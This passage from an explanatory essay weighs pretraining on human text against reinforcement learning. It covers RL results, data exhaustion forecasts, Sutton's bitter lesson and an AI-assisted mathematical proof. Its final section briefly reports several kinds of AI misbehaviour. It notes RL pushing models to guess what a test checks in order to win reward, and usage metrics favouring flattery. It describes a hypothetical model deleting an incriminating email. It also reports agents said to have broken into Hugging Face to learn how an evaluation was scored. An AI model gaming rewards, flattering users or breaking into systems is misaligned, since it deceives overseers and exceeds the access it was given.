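| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 2 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 12 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 47,000 | 0.0008% |

The last column matters for the common method of comparing answers within a group, which doesn't change the model when all the answers get the same mark. The figures are the same for a model that is nearly always right, so a model learns as little from easy problems as from impossible ones. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

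Text provides much more information than a reward does. The small GPT-2 from the start of this account still had a loss of 4.7 bits per token at the end of its training, so a 1,000-token page contains about 4,700 bits that it couldn't predict. Much of that is arbitrary word choice, but the reward for an attempt of the same length at a maths problem provides at most one bit, which doesn't show which step of the answer was responsible for the result.

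A few bits of information can still change a model's behaviour a lot if the model already has several ways to behave. Picking the best of 1,000 strategies takes ten bits, whereas writing out a new strategy might take thousands. So the small amount of information in rewards is a serious obstacle for a network with random weights, but much less of one for a network that has learned from text.

Karpathy told Patel that he thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for simple motor tasks, not for solving problems. He still wants researchers to use it after pretraining.

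### R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had made a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its V3 base model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. During training, its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score was 86.7%.

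DeepSeek didn't teach R1-Zero how to reason, but during RL its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its steps or tried another approach. It also switched languages mid-answer and was hard to follow. For R1, the model meant for users, DeepSeek added a round of supervised training on readable examples before RL.

R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights, but R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on a great deal of human mathematics. That model already had some of the habits that RL seemed to produce. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the V3 base model sometimes reconsidered its own answers before any RL. DeepSeek has also acknowledged that V3's pretraining data included web pages with answers written by other companies' models. R1-Zero therefore shows that a reward can make an occasional habit reliable, but not that the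 reward created the habit.

### Does RL add ability or only reliability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tried to separate how reliably a model solves problems from whether it can solve them at all. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k with a large *k* comes closer to measuring capability.

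They compared base models with versions of the same models after RL, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions were better when *k* was small. As *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. An invented pair of problems shows how this can happen:

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
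|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | over 99% |
| After RL | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

RL has made the model much better at problem A and almost twice as good overall, but the model has nearly lost the ability to solve problem B. Most of the rewards came from A, and changes that helped with A happened to make the right approach to B rarer. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods mostly make a model more likely to give correct answers it could already give. Supervised training on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

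A large *k*, however, makes it easier to get the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and they found valid solutions among them. They also saw the crossover in programming, where passing a set of tests by luck is much harder.

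Most users want one good answer and would accept the trade in the table. But the trade matters for further training, because if the chance of solving problem B falls from 2% to 0.1%, the next round of RL will need about 20 times as many attempts to produce one success.

The crossover doesn't happen at small values of *k*. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary RL to a model with four billion weights that had already had some supervised training. On the 2024 AIME, its pass@1 rose from 20.6% to 27.6%, and pass@8 rose more, from 40.3% to 49.8%. If RL had only made the model repeat its most likely answers, pass@8 should have stayed level or fallen.

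Researchers at NVIDIA replied that the RL runs in such comparisons were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025) they trained a small reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, and they periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that the penalty wouldn't stop it from improving. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed in every sample. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@128 fell, as Yue and colleagues would have expected.

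Neither side in this exchange knew exactly what its models had seen in pretraining. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) avoided this problem by inventing the skills. The researchers taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, one at a time, then used RL to train it on problems that required two operations in a row. The model learned to combine pairs it hadn't practised together and improved on chains of three or more. Supervised training on the same problems didn't produce either result.

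*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the pretraining as well by training small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were just beyond what the model could already do. RL could also transfer a skill to another kind of story, but only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that kind.

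These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right half the time, and RL on ten-step problems raises this to 90%. The model could already do every step, so in one sense RL has added nothing. But the chance of completing a 40-step solution rises from about one in a trillion to 1.5%. No practical number of samples from the original model would have included that solution, while the trained model finds it in about 70 tries on average. Making familiar steps more reliable can therefore give a model abilities it lacked in practice.

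### What must pretraining supply?

Two base models can perform very differently after the same RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen's accuracy rose to about 60%, while Llama's levelled off at about 30%.

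Before RL, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches some of the time, but Llama rarely did. The researchers then gave Llama a short round of supervised training on solutions that showed four habits: checking, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. After that, the same RL brought Llama up to Qwen's level. This worked even when the example solutions had wrong answers, as long as they showed the habits. Llama also caught up with RL after further pretraining on mathematical web text selected and rewritten to contain more of these habits.

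This experiment is good evidence for Karpathy's view of pretraining as a starting point, though it tested only small models on one game. It also shows that the useful part of that starting point may be unexpected, since a few demonstrations of how to recover from a wrong answer would have helped Llama more than a library of correct ones.

Foster and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, makes coverage the quantity that matters: roughly, how many answers one must draw from the base model before a good one appears. Developers usually track the average loss instead, and the two can disagree. Imagine a set of questions with one right answer each:

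- Model A gives the right answer a probability of 10% on every question. Its average loss is 2.30.
- Model B gives it 90% on nine questions out of ten and one in a billion on the rest. Its average loss is 2.17.

Model B has the lower loss and looks much better when each model answers once. But model A will usually find the right answer to each question within 16 tries, so RL can improve it on all of them. On a tenth of the questions, model B will almost never find the right answer.

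Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this gap in *The Coverage Principle*. They measure coverage by how often a model gives a good answer less than 1/*N* of the probability that the source of the training data gives it. They prove that keeping these failures rare is necessary and sufficient for success when drawing about *N* answers and keeping the best. They also show that training a model to predict the next token tends to improve coverage, even though coverage isn't the training objective, and that coverage can improve on new text faster than the average loss does. This is because the loss adds up small errors over every token of a long answer, while coverage worsens only if those errors push a good answer's probability below the threshold.

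The theorems describe what a learner can achieve from a particular starting point with a given set of problems, so they don't place a permanent ceiling on RL. Once a model has learned to solve some easier problems, it has better coverage of the harder ones, as happened with Prakash and Buvanesh's maps. But something has to provide that sequence of problems, and no step up in difficulty can be too large for the model.

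### Rewards during pretraining

Developers usually finish pretraining before they start RL. In 2025 several groups tried using RL to train models on ordinary text. The model writes some reasoning before it predicts what comes next, and the actual text determines its reward, so nobody needs to write questions or a program that checks the answers.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their version Reinforcement Pre-Training. For each chosen position in a text, the model writes eight lines of reasoning, each ending in a prediction. Each prediction gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 otherwise. The researchers used solutions to competition maths problems and skipped positions where the next token was easy to guess. On the hardest tokens, the trained model was right 23.75% of the time. The original model was right 20.43% of the time when it predicted directly but only 1.41% when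 it reasoned first, so the training had to teach it to reason usefully about this unfamiliar task.

The method takes a lot of compute, since the model may write thousands of tokens to predict one. The experiment also started from a model that had learned to reason by training on R1's answers, so it doesn't show that the method works on a base model.

In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) started from a base model and replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the logarithm of the correct next token's probability after the model has written its reasoning, minus the logarithm of its probability without any reasoning. The second probability comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model. If reasoning raises the token's probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is ln 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the reward is −0.69.

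Rewarding reasoning by how much it raises a token's log-probability largely avoids the problem of rare rewards. Reasoning that raises the probability from one in a million to two in a million receives a reward of 0.69, the same as reasoning that raises it from 40% to 80%. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the first improvement would almost certainly receive no reward.

The method raised the average score of a base model with 1.7 billion weights from 30.3% to 36.0% on eight sets of mathematics and science questions. Ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to only 30.9%. After all the models received the same supervised training and RL, the advantage over ordinary pretraining fell by half, from 5.2 points to 2.6. So later training would have taught the model some of what the method teaches it early.

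Li and colleagues train a model to predict a whole sentence of a document, either the next one or a missing one in the middle, and reward it when another language model judges that the prediction means the same as the original. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, a four-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% after this training, up from 31.3%. The model couldn't do the prediction task until it had supervised training in following instructions.

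All three methods use human text differently from ordinary pretraining. The text supplies the standard for judging a prediction, but the model has to find the reasoning behind the prediction by trial and error. This is much closer to how a young finch uses its father's song. It also partly answers Sutton's complaint that language models learn only from examples of what to do. But the model still earns its reward by matching what somebody wrote, even when the writer was wrong.

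### Can a mind that began by copying people exceed them?

A network trained only to copy people can outperform each of them. *Transcendence* (2024) describes networks that learned chess only by predicting the moves of weak players, rated up to 1,000. When the networks played only moves to which they gave a high probability, they reached a rating of about 1,500. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest make different mistakes, a network that copies these proportions also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that plays the most common move always finds it. This works only if people's mistakes differ. When most people make the same mistake, a network that chooses the most common answer does worse than the average person.

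Going beyond what anyone knows is harder, and the best evidence that it's possible now comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how much the number of primes up to a given point can differ from a simple estimate. Claude's training text can't have contained a proof, because nobody had one.

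MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) gives Alpöge's account of how the work was divided. He guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

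Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. One person checking ten pages an hour, full time, would need about 12 years, but Lean, a program that checks proofs, made that unnecessary. People still had to confirm that the statement Lean had checked was the Riemann hypothesis, so they compared it with an agreed version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Others rebuilt the proof independently and ran it through several checking programs. According to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), the Lean community then declared its "full confidence" in the result.

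Claude had made a smaller discovery on its own that August. It was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the locations of the zeta function's zeros. It failed, but found a new result about those zeros while trying. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work and its relation to earlier research, while Claude and another employee produced a version that Lean could check.

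Each stage of training and checking probably contributed something different:

| | The August result | The Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Knowledge of earlier work, which the result extends | Knowledge of mathematics and of how to write Lean |
| RL | Probably the ability to sustain a long argument and drop failing approaches | Probably the same |
| Proof checking | Confirmed a result that Claude had already found | Made a proof of 250,000 pages trustworthy |
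| People | Chose the problem and reviewed the result | Chose the problem and guided the search |

The row for RL is an inference from experiments like R1-Zero, because these accounts describe how Claude was used, not how Anthropic trained it. DeepMind has described the training of its own system, AlphaProof, in more detail. It pretrained a network on code and mathematics, then trained it on human-written Lean proofs. In the RL stage, the network practised on about 80 million formal problems, and Lean determined the rewards. Lean also checked the system's final proofs. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

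In another project, Claude agents took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Anthropic says people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. The work was enormous, but the agents could build on a known proof, while the Riemann hypothesis required an argument that nobody had found.

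*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, a Schneier on Security essay that discusses Claude's earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, divides AI's mathematical results into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others apply known techniques to problems where no expert had thought of using them. The essay treats this as a limitation, and Alpöge's remark about making two ideas work together suggests that the Riemann proof may partly belong to the second group. But much of the best human mathematics also belongs to that group. Finding a combination that every expert had missed for 167 years goes beyond copying experts, even if they had written down every idea in it.

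Alpöge chose the direction, so the proof doesn't show that Claude is a better mathematician than he is. The August result is better evidence of what the model can do alone, but it was a smaller discovery. Together, the two results show that a system that starts from human text can go beyond what people already know.

### Sutton's argument about discovery

Sutton might seem to have denied this in his June 2026 speech, where he said that ordinary generative models don't evaluate what they produce. He compared them to the paper in an old researchers' joke, whose good parts aren't new and whose new parts aren't good. When a model's output is good, he argued, the credit usually belongs to the examples it learned from. When the output is new, it has departed from those examples, and for questions of fact people call such departures hallucinations.

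The evaluation can come from outside the model. The Decoder reports that he accepts many sources, including a person who picks the best of several images, a checkmate, a program that runs correctly and a valid proof. The Riemann proof fits his account well. Claude and Alpöge varied their approaches, Alpöge and Lean evaluated them, and they kept what worked.

The August result fits Sutton's argument less well, since Claude had found it before anyone checked it in Lean. The model's own reasoning most likely led it to keep a sound argument and discard the unsound ones. Sutton could reply that RL taught the model to evaluate, in which case it is no longer purely generative. That reply is fair, but it limits his argument to base models that produce one answer and stop, and few developers now rely on those for research.

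AI's success in mathematics hasn't changed Sutton's view that the subject is a special case because its rules are known. He told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that no AI system yet learns a model of how things work and then plans with it.

Javed admitted there might be counterexamples, and Dreamer is arguably one, since it learned how Minecraft works and then practised inside its own predictions. He then narrowed his claim to say that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself. Dreamer predicts what will happen step by step, whereas a person planning a trip thinks about catching a flight, not about each leg movement. Javed believes major scientific advances depend on the same missing skill, because a scientist has to form a new concept from experience before planning with it.

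Knowing the rules is enough for a computer to check a proof, but not to find one. Mathematicians had also known the rules, and they had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. A proof can continue in so many valid ways that trying them at random is hopeless, so a system needs a good sense of which are promising. Claude began to develop that sense through pretraining on what mathematicians had written.

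The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a much broader conclusion. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. On this view, whether something can be tested matters more than Sutton's distinction between known and unknown rules. For example, an engineer can test whether a new chip design uses less power without a complete theory of how chips work.

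Tests differ in speed, though. A computer can check millions of attempted proofs in a day, while a chemistry laboratory might run ten experiments. At that rate, the first success would take about 100 days on average if one idea in a thousand works, and about 270 years if one in a million does. A good prior is even more valuable where tests are slow than it is in mathematics, because the laboratory can't make up for a bad one with more attempts. Human text can supply much of that prior where scientists have recorded what they tried, including what failed, but they publish their failures much less often than their successes.

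## Does the bitter lesson rule this route out?

A good prior can still be a poor choice in the long run. The bitter lesson is a generalization from history, so it can't rule out pretraining by itself. It is a strong warning only if whatever held back earlier methods could also hold back pretraining. Sutton and Javed see three dangers: human text will run out, nothing made to replace it will work, and laboratories that have built everything around pretraining won't be able to switch to another method. Any of these could be true without the others.

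### How much text is left?

The best-known estimate of the stock of public human text good enough to train on comes from the research institute Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for training on the same text several times and excludes private messages, pictures and video.

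Published training sets are still well below that. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives the size of the web text used to train GPT-2. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the figures for Meta's Llama models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives them for the larger of DeepSeek's two models.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
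|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 9 billion | 0.003% |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |

The number of training tokens roughly doubled in the two years between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At that pace, a training run would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2032. Villalobos and colleagues expect, with 80% confidence, that developers will use up the stock of human text between 2026 and 2032.

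Some developers may be using text much faster. For a fixed training budget, a model performs best with about 20 tokens per weight. Developers often use many more, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues projected that models trained at five times the optimal ratio would exhaust the stock of text by 2027, and models trained at 100 times the ratio by 2025. Patel and Han say that leading models now use up to 100 times the optimal ratio. If both are right, some companies may already have run out, but outsiders can't check because the leading American laboratories rarely publish the size of their training sets.

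Such forecasts have been too early before. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and papers, and that repeating text a few times does little harm. Running out of text also wouldn't stop progress immediately. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could still improve their models by making them larger, with gains equivalent to up to about 100 times more computation before they levelled off.

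Better selection also gets more out of the same text. Patel and Han took one model design and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. Newer text collections cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, for a combined factor of about 44. But Patel and Han doubt that selection helps large models as much. A large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too, and a developer who filters strictly has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger, lower-quality collection.

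### Pretraining loss in 2026

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. Almost two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published evidence that pretraining was speeding up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of the intelligence this produces. To support a proposal for shared safety limits, he released the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of company code that they hadn't trained on.

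GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Small differences in loss compound over many tokens. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical token 16% more likely, and a typical passage of 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, about 3 million times more likely.

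Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

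So pretraining had not reached its end in 2024. Sutskever's claim could still hold as worded, since pretraining in 2026 may differ a lot from pretraining as people knew it then. The loss record is strong evidence against a plateau, but weak evidence about how much useful human text is left, because it doesn't show what the models learned from. Loss could have fallen because OpenAI used larger models, better algorithms, a higher proportion of code, or text written by other models.

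The speed-up may not last, either. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. On this account, a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research at once, and OpenAI then had enough spare computing power to train several larger models in quick succession. If so, loss should fall more slowly once this catch-up ends.

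The measurements are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a new token list OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A passage with a total loss of 90 has a loss per token of 0.90 if the list splits it into 100 tokens, but 1.00 if a list with longer tokens splits it into 90. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were, and the early part of the record would look too flat. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

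Even an accurate loss doesn't measure what a finished model can do. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, although the two have tracked each other surprisingly well. There are large exceptions. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

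In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no break in trend to match the break in loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Loss measures prediction one token at a time, while solving a hard problem may take thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a model can improve at either without improving equally at the other.

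A lower loss is still useful information about a model's starting point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has been falling too.

### Can anything replace human text?

Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked Sutton in an interview whether synthetic data, which programs generate, could take developers beyond the data already on the internet. He called it "just a big mistake".

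Sutton's reason is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, which he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. He considers this obvious because the world contains many other agents. Two agents of equal size can't hold complete models of each other, since each would need to fit the other inside itself along with everything else it knows. An agent therefore has to approximate. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent must keep learning as it meets new parts. A program that generates data describes a much smaller world, which can't include what an investor is thinking or how a particular robot's motors have worn down.

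Javed objected that somebody has to decide what data to generate, since he could easily write a program whose output would make a model worse. Huang suggested using the loss curve to decide, since it shows which data helped more. Javed answered by asking who would produce the data if every engineer at the laboratories went on holiday. He gave the example of a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat. To create training data for it, experts would first have to work out what the right data is, and simulating 50 different universes wouldn't help until they had. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't have to wait for experts to do this.

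Text could still give such a drone a start. A model can learn from it that sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so an echo from a wall 1.7 metres away takes about 10 milliseconds to return. But the drone has to fly, as Javed says, to learn how its own propellers drown out the echo and which curtains in the building absorb it. People also have to build the drone and decide what to reward, so learning from experience depends on them too.

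Much synthetic data comes from checked attempts at problems rather than from a small invented world. A model attempts a problem, something outside the model checks the attempt, and the model learns from the result. AlphaProof learned this way, with Lean checking its proofs. People had to write Lean, but nobody had to mark attempts at 80 million problems. The supply of good checks limits this method, but one check can serve for an enormous number of examples.

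The check has to reject nearly all wrong answers when right answers are rare. Suppose a model makes a million attempts, 1% of them are right, and the check accepts all 10,000 right answers. If it also accepts 0.1% of the wrong answers, 990 get through, and 91% of the resulting data is right. If it accepts 5% of them, 49,500 get through, and only 17% of the data is right. Further training on that data might teach the model to satisfy the check instead of solving the problem.

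This helps explain why synthetic data has a mixed reputation. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) objects that nobody can verify it in open-ended subjects, and that it lacks the variety of human language. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas where it can be checked well, such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek filters mass-produced text out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models can deteriorate when they train on the output of other models. But it adds data about agents at work to make its models better at programming.

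*It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe for training language models. Such a recipe may still depend on people indirectly if a model that learned from human text writes the new text. Patel and Han consider it obvious that laboratories use synthetic data widely, but they didn't test whether it can replace human text without making models worse. They warn that if it can't, the main source of pretraining progress will stall.

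The question about the engineers' holiday also has a partial answer. Patel and Han cite an observation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training data by experiment. They would train models on different data and measure which did better, much as Huang suggested. This could remove people from the choice of data where measurement is easy, but measuring the drone's performance would still require flying it.

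Huang also pointed to self-driving car companies that train mostly in simulation and then adjust to real roads. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to build those simulators, find where they differed from reality, and fix them. He wants agents to learn their own simulators instead, as Dreamer did in Minecraft, so that an agent can correct its model of the world when a prediction fails.

The big world hypothesis supports that demand well, but it doesn't count against starting from text. A bigger world makes the cold start worse, because a random action is less likely to produce a useful result. The hypothesis matters less for proving theorems, since a valid proof remains valid after a model's release, than for work that depends on a particular customer's habits, which were never in the training data and may change next month.

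### Are the laboratories locked in?

Sutton told Patel in 2025 that it is partly "a sociological or industry question" whether language models will reach the limits of their data and lose to systems that learn from experience. Sutton blamed researchers' attachment to human knowledge, but in 2026 Javed blamed money. Javed thinks a new kind of learning algorithm would perform worse than language models at first, and that the big laboratories are too "locked into a product" to accept this, even if the algorithm would eventually reach similar performance with less energy.

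Lock-in can waste years and ruin the companies that move last, but in all four cases in Sutton's essay, the field eventually changed its methods. About two years after DeepMind's first Go program, which had started from human games, beat Fan Hui, the company replaced it with one that hadn't used them. Researchers have also gone in the other direction, training Dreamer 4 on human examples after the earlier Dreamer had found diamonds without them.

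The growth of reinforcement learning (RL) is some evidence that laboratories can shift to new training methods. xAI probably used almost as much computation for RL as for pretraining to make Grok 4, released in July 2025. According to the pseudonymous AI blogger nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, progress at OpenAI became about twice as fast in 2024, and a similar change followed at Anthropic in late 2025. He suspects that both were one-time effects of large-scale RL on reasoning, which the companies adopted at different times. If he is right, two competitors shifted to a new source of progress soon after it began to produce results.

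Using a larger share of computation for RL doesn't mean leaving human text behind, however. RL still begins with a base model. Its share of computation also overstates how much a model learns from rewards, since each attempt takes a lot of computation and yields little information. And people still choose what the model practises. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time developers began to use more RL and longer reasoning, but not on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible reason is that RL training hasn't focused on such conditions. If that's right, models are improving fastest where people have built training environments for them, and developers have replaced some dependence on human text with dependence on human choices of task.

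OpenAI also went back to improving pretraining in 2026. This looks more like spending on whatever works than attachment to human knowledge. Anthropic evidently assumes its competitors are flexible too, since Lorica reports that it warned that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of RL.

The lock-in claim can't be properly tested until a rival method works, because until then large laboratories that couldn't switch methods would look the same as ones that had no better method to switch to. Sutton and Javed have at least chosen a measurable target, a model with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current hardware. Sutton expects hardware to become about 100 times more efficient in ten years, so he thinks the equivalent today is 2,000 watts. If Oak Lab got near that figure with a capable system and the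 large laboratories still ignored it, Javed's diagnosis would look right.

### Is a frozen model the fault of pretraining?

Sutton's most frequent complaint about language models is that developers freeze their weights before release. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining and objects to what happens afterward. On that view, freezing the weights is a choice about how to release a model. Sutton says people make a language model's knowledge correct during post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and then freeze it to keep it correct. If the weights changed with every conversation, the model could lose abilities or safeguards that developers had tested. Sutton wants a mind that can keep its own knowledge coherent as it learns, which he says is probably Oak Lab's biggest ambition.

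Pretraining may still be part of the problem. If Javed is right that developers can't add continual learning to today's base models, they need a different training algorithm, though it could use the same human text.

Researchers could test this directly by pretraining two networks on identical text, one in the usual way and one with Javed's algorithms, then giving both new documents one at a time and measuring how much each learned and forgot. A large advantage for Javed's network would count against current pretraining methods, but not against learning from text.

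### What would count against each view?

The positive half of Sutton's mixed verdict on language models holds up, because text has already let developers use an enormous amount of computation. The negative half is that relying on human knowledge "eventually holds us back", but he doesn't say when. One could take 2032 as the reference date, since Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock of human text to be fully in use by then. If systems that started from text were still leading the field and improving several years later, that would count against his claim.

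If those improvements came from RL, though, Sutton could reply that experience had overtaken human knowledge, as he predicted. A better test would give increasing amounts of computation to two systems that both learn from experience, only one of which started from text. If the bitter lesson holds, the system without text will catch up and then pull ahead. This happened in Go within a day of training. In StarCraft it hadn't happened when the smaller tests stopped after 10 billion steps. If the system that started from text kept or widened its lead over several large increases in computation, on tasks less tidy than games, there would be good reason to doubt Sutton's prediction.

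The opposite result would count against Karpathy, who treats the bitter lesson as an ideal to pursue and perhaps never reach. If a system that started without human text matched language models at open-ended work for a similar cost, the ideal would be within reach and there would be no practical reason to settle for less. His view is harder to refute than Sutton's, because he says only that the ideal may be out of reach, and he expects that better ideas exist. His view would fit both years of failed attempts to do without text and a late success.

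Patel compares human text to fossil fuel, claiming that developers needed it to get this far and can later do without more of it. The same successful system would cast doubt on the first claim, especially if people could have built it with the computers of 2020. To test the second, developers could train each generation of models on experience that the previous generation had gathered and checked, with no new human text. Steady improvement over several generations would support Patel. If progress stopped each time until developers found more human writing, text would not be a temporary fuel, and Sutton's worry about its limits would be justified.

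## What motives come with each starting point?

A learner's starting point affects what it tends to do as well as what it can do. Evolution gives an animal drives such as hunger, fear and attachment, while pretraining gives a network descriptions of people who have those drives. A person usually writes "I'm starving" because they are hungry, whereas a base model produces the sentence because people tend to write it in similar passages.

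A description of a motive can still lead to action. For example, a model that controls an email account and is playing a frightened employee might delete an incriminating message, because such an employee probably would.

### Survival and upvotes

Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, a short post from November 2025, compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world and have young. Selection gave them fear, anger and disgust, along with drives for power and status. Social animals also devote a lot of their brains to bonding and to telling friends from enemies. He sees different pressures on language models:

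- Pretraining provides most of the training signal, and it makes a model a "shape shifter" that can imitate any region of human text.
- RL on sets of problems encourages it to guess what the task is really testing, so as to collect the reward.
- Companies compare versions of a model by how many people use them each day, which favours flattery.

Karpathy thinks this also explains why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal that fails at one important task may die, so selection favours being passable at everything. A model faces no comparable threat when it fails at a task such as counting the letters in "strawberry".

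The post offers hypotheses and no experiments, but some evidence supports the second pressure. In August 2026 METR found that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation's scoring worked.

Karpathy warns that people who think of language models as animals will predict them badly. He admits the distinction is blurry, because the models have absorbed so much human writing. It matters a great deal for safety how much of their behaviour still comes from that writing and how much from later pressures.

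### Imitators and reward-seekers

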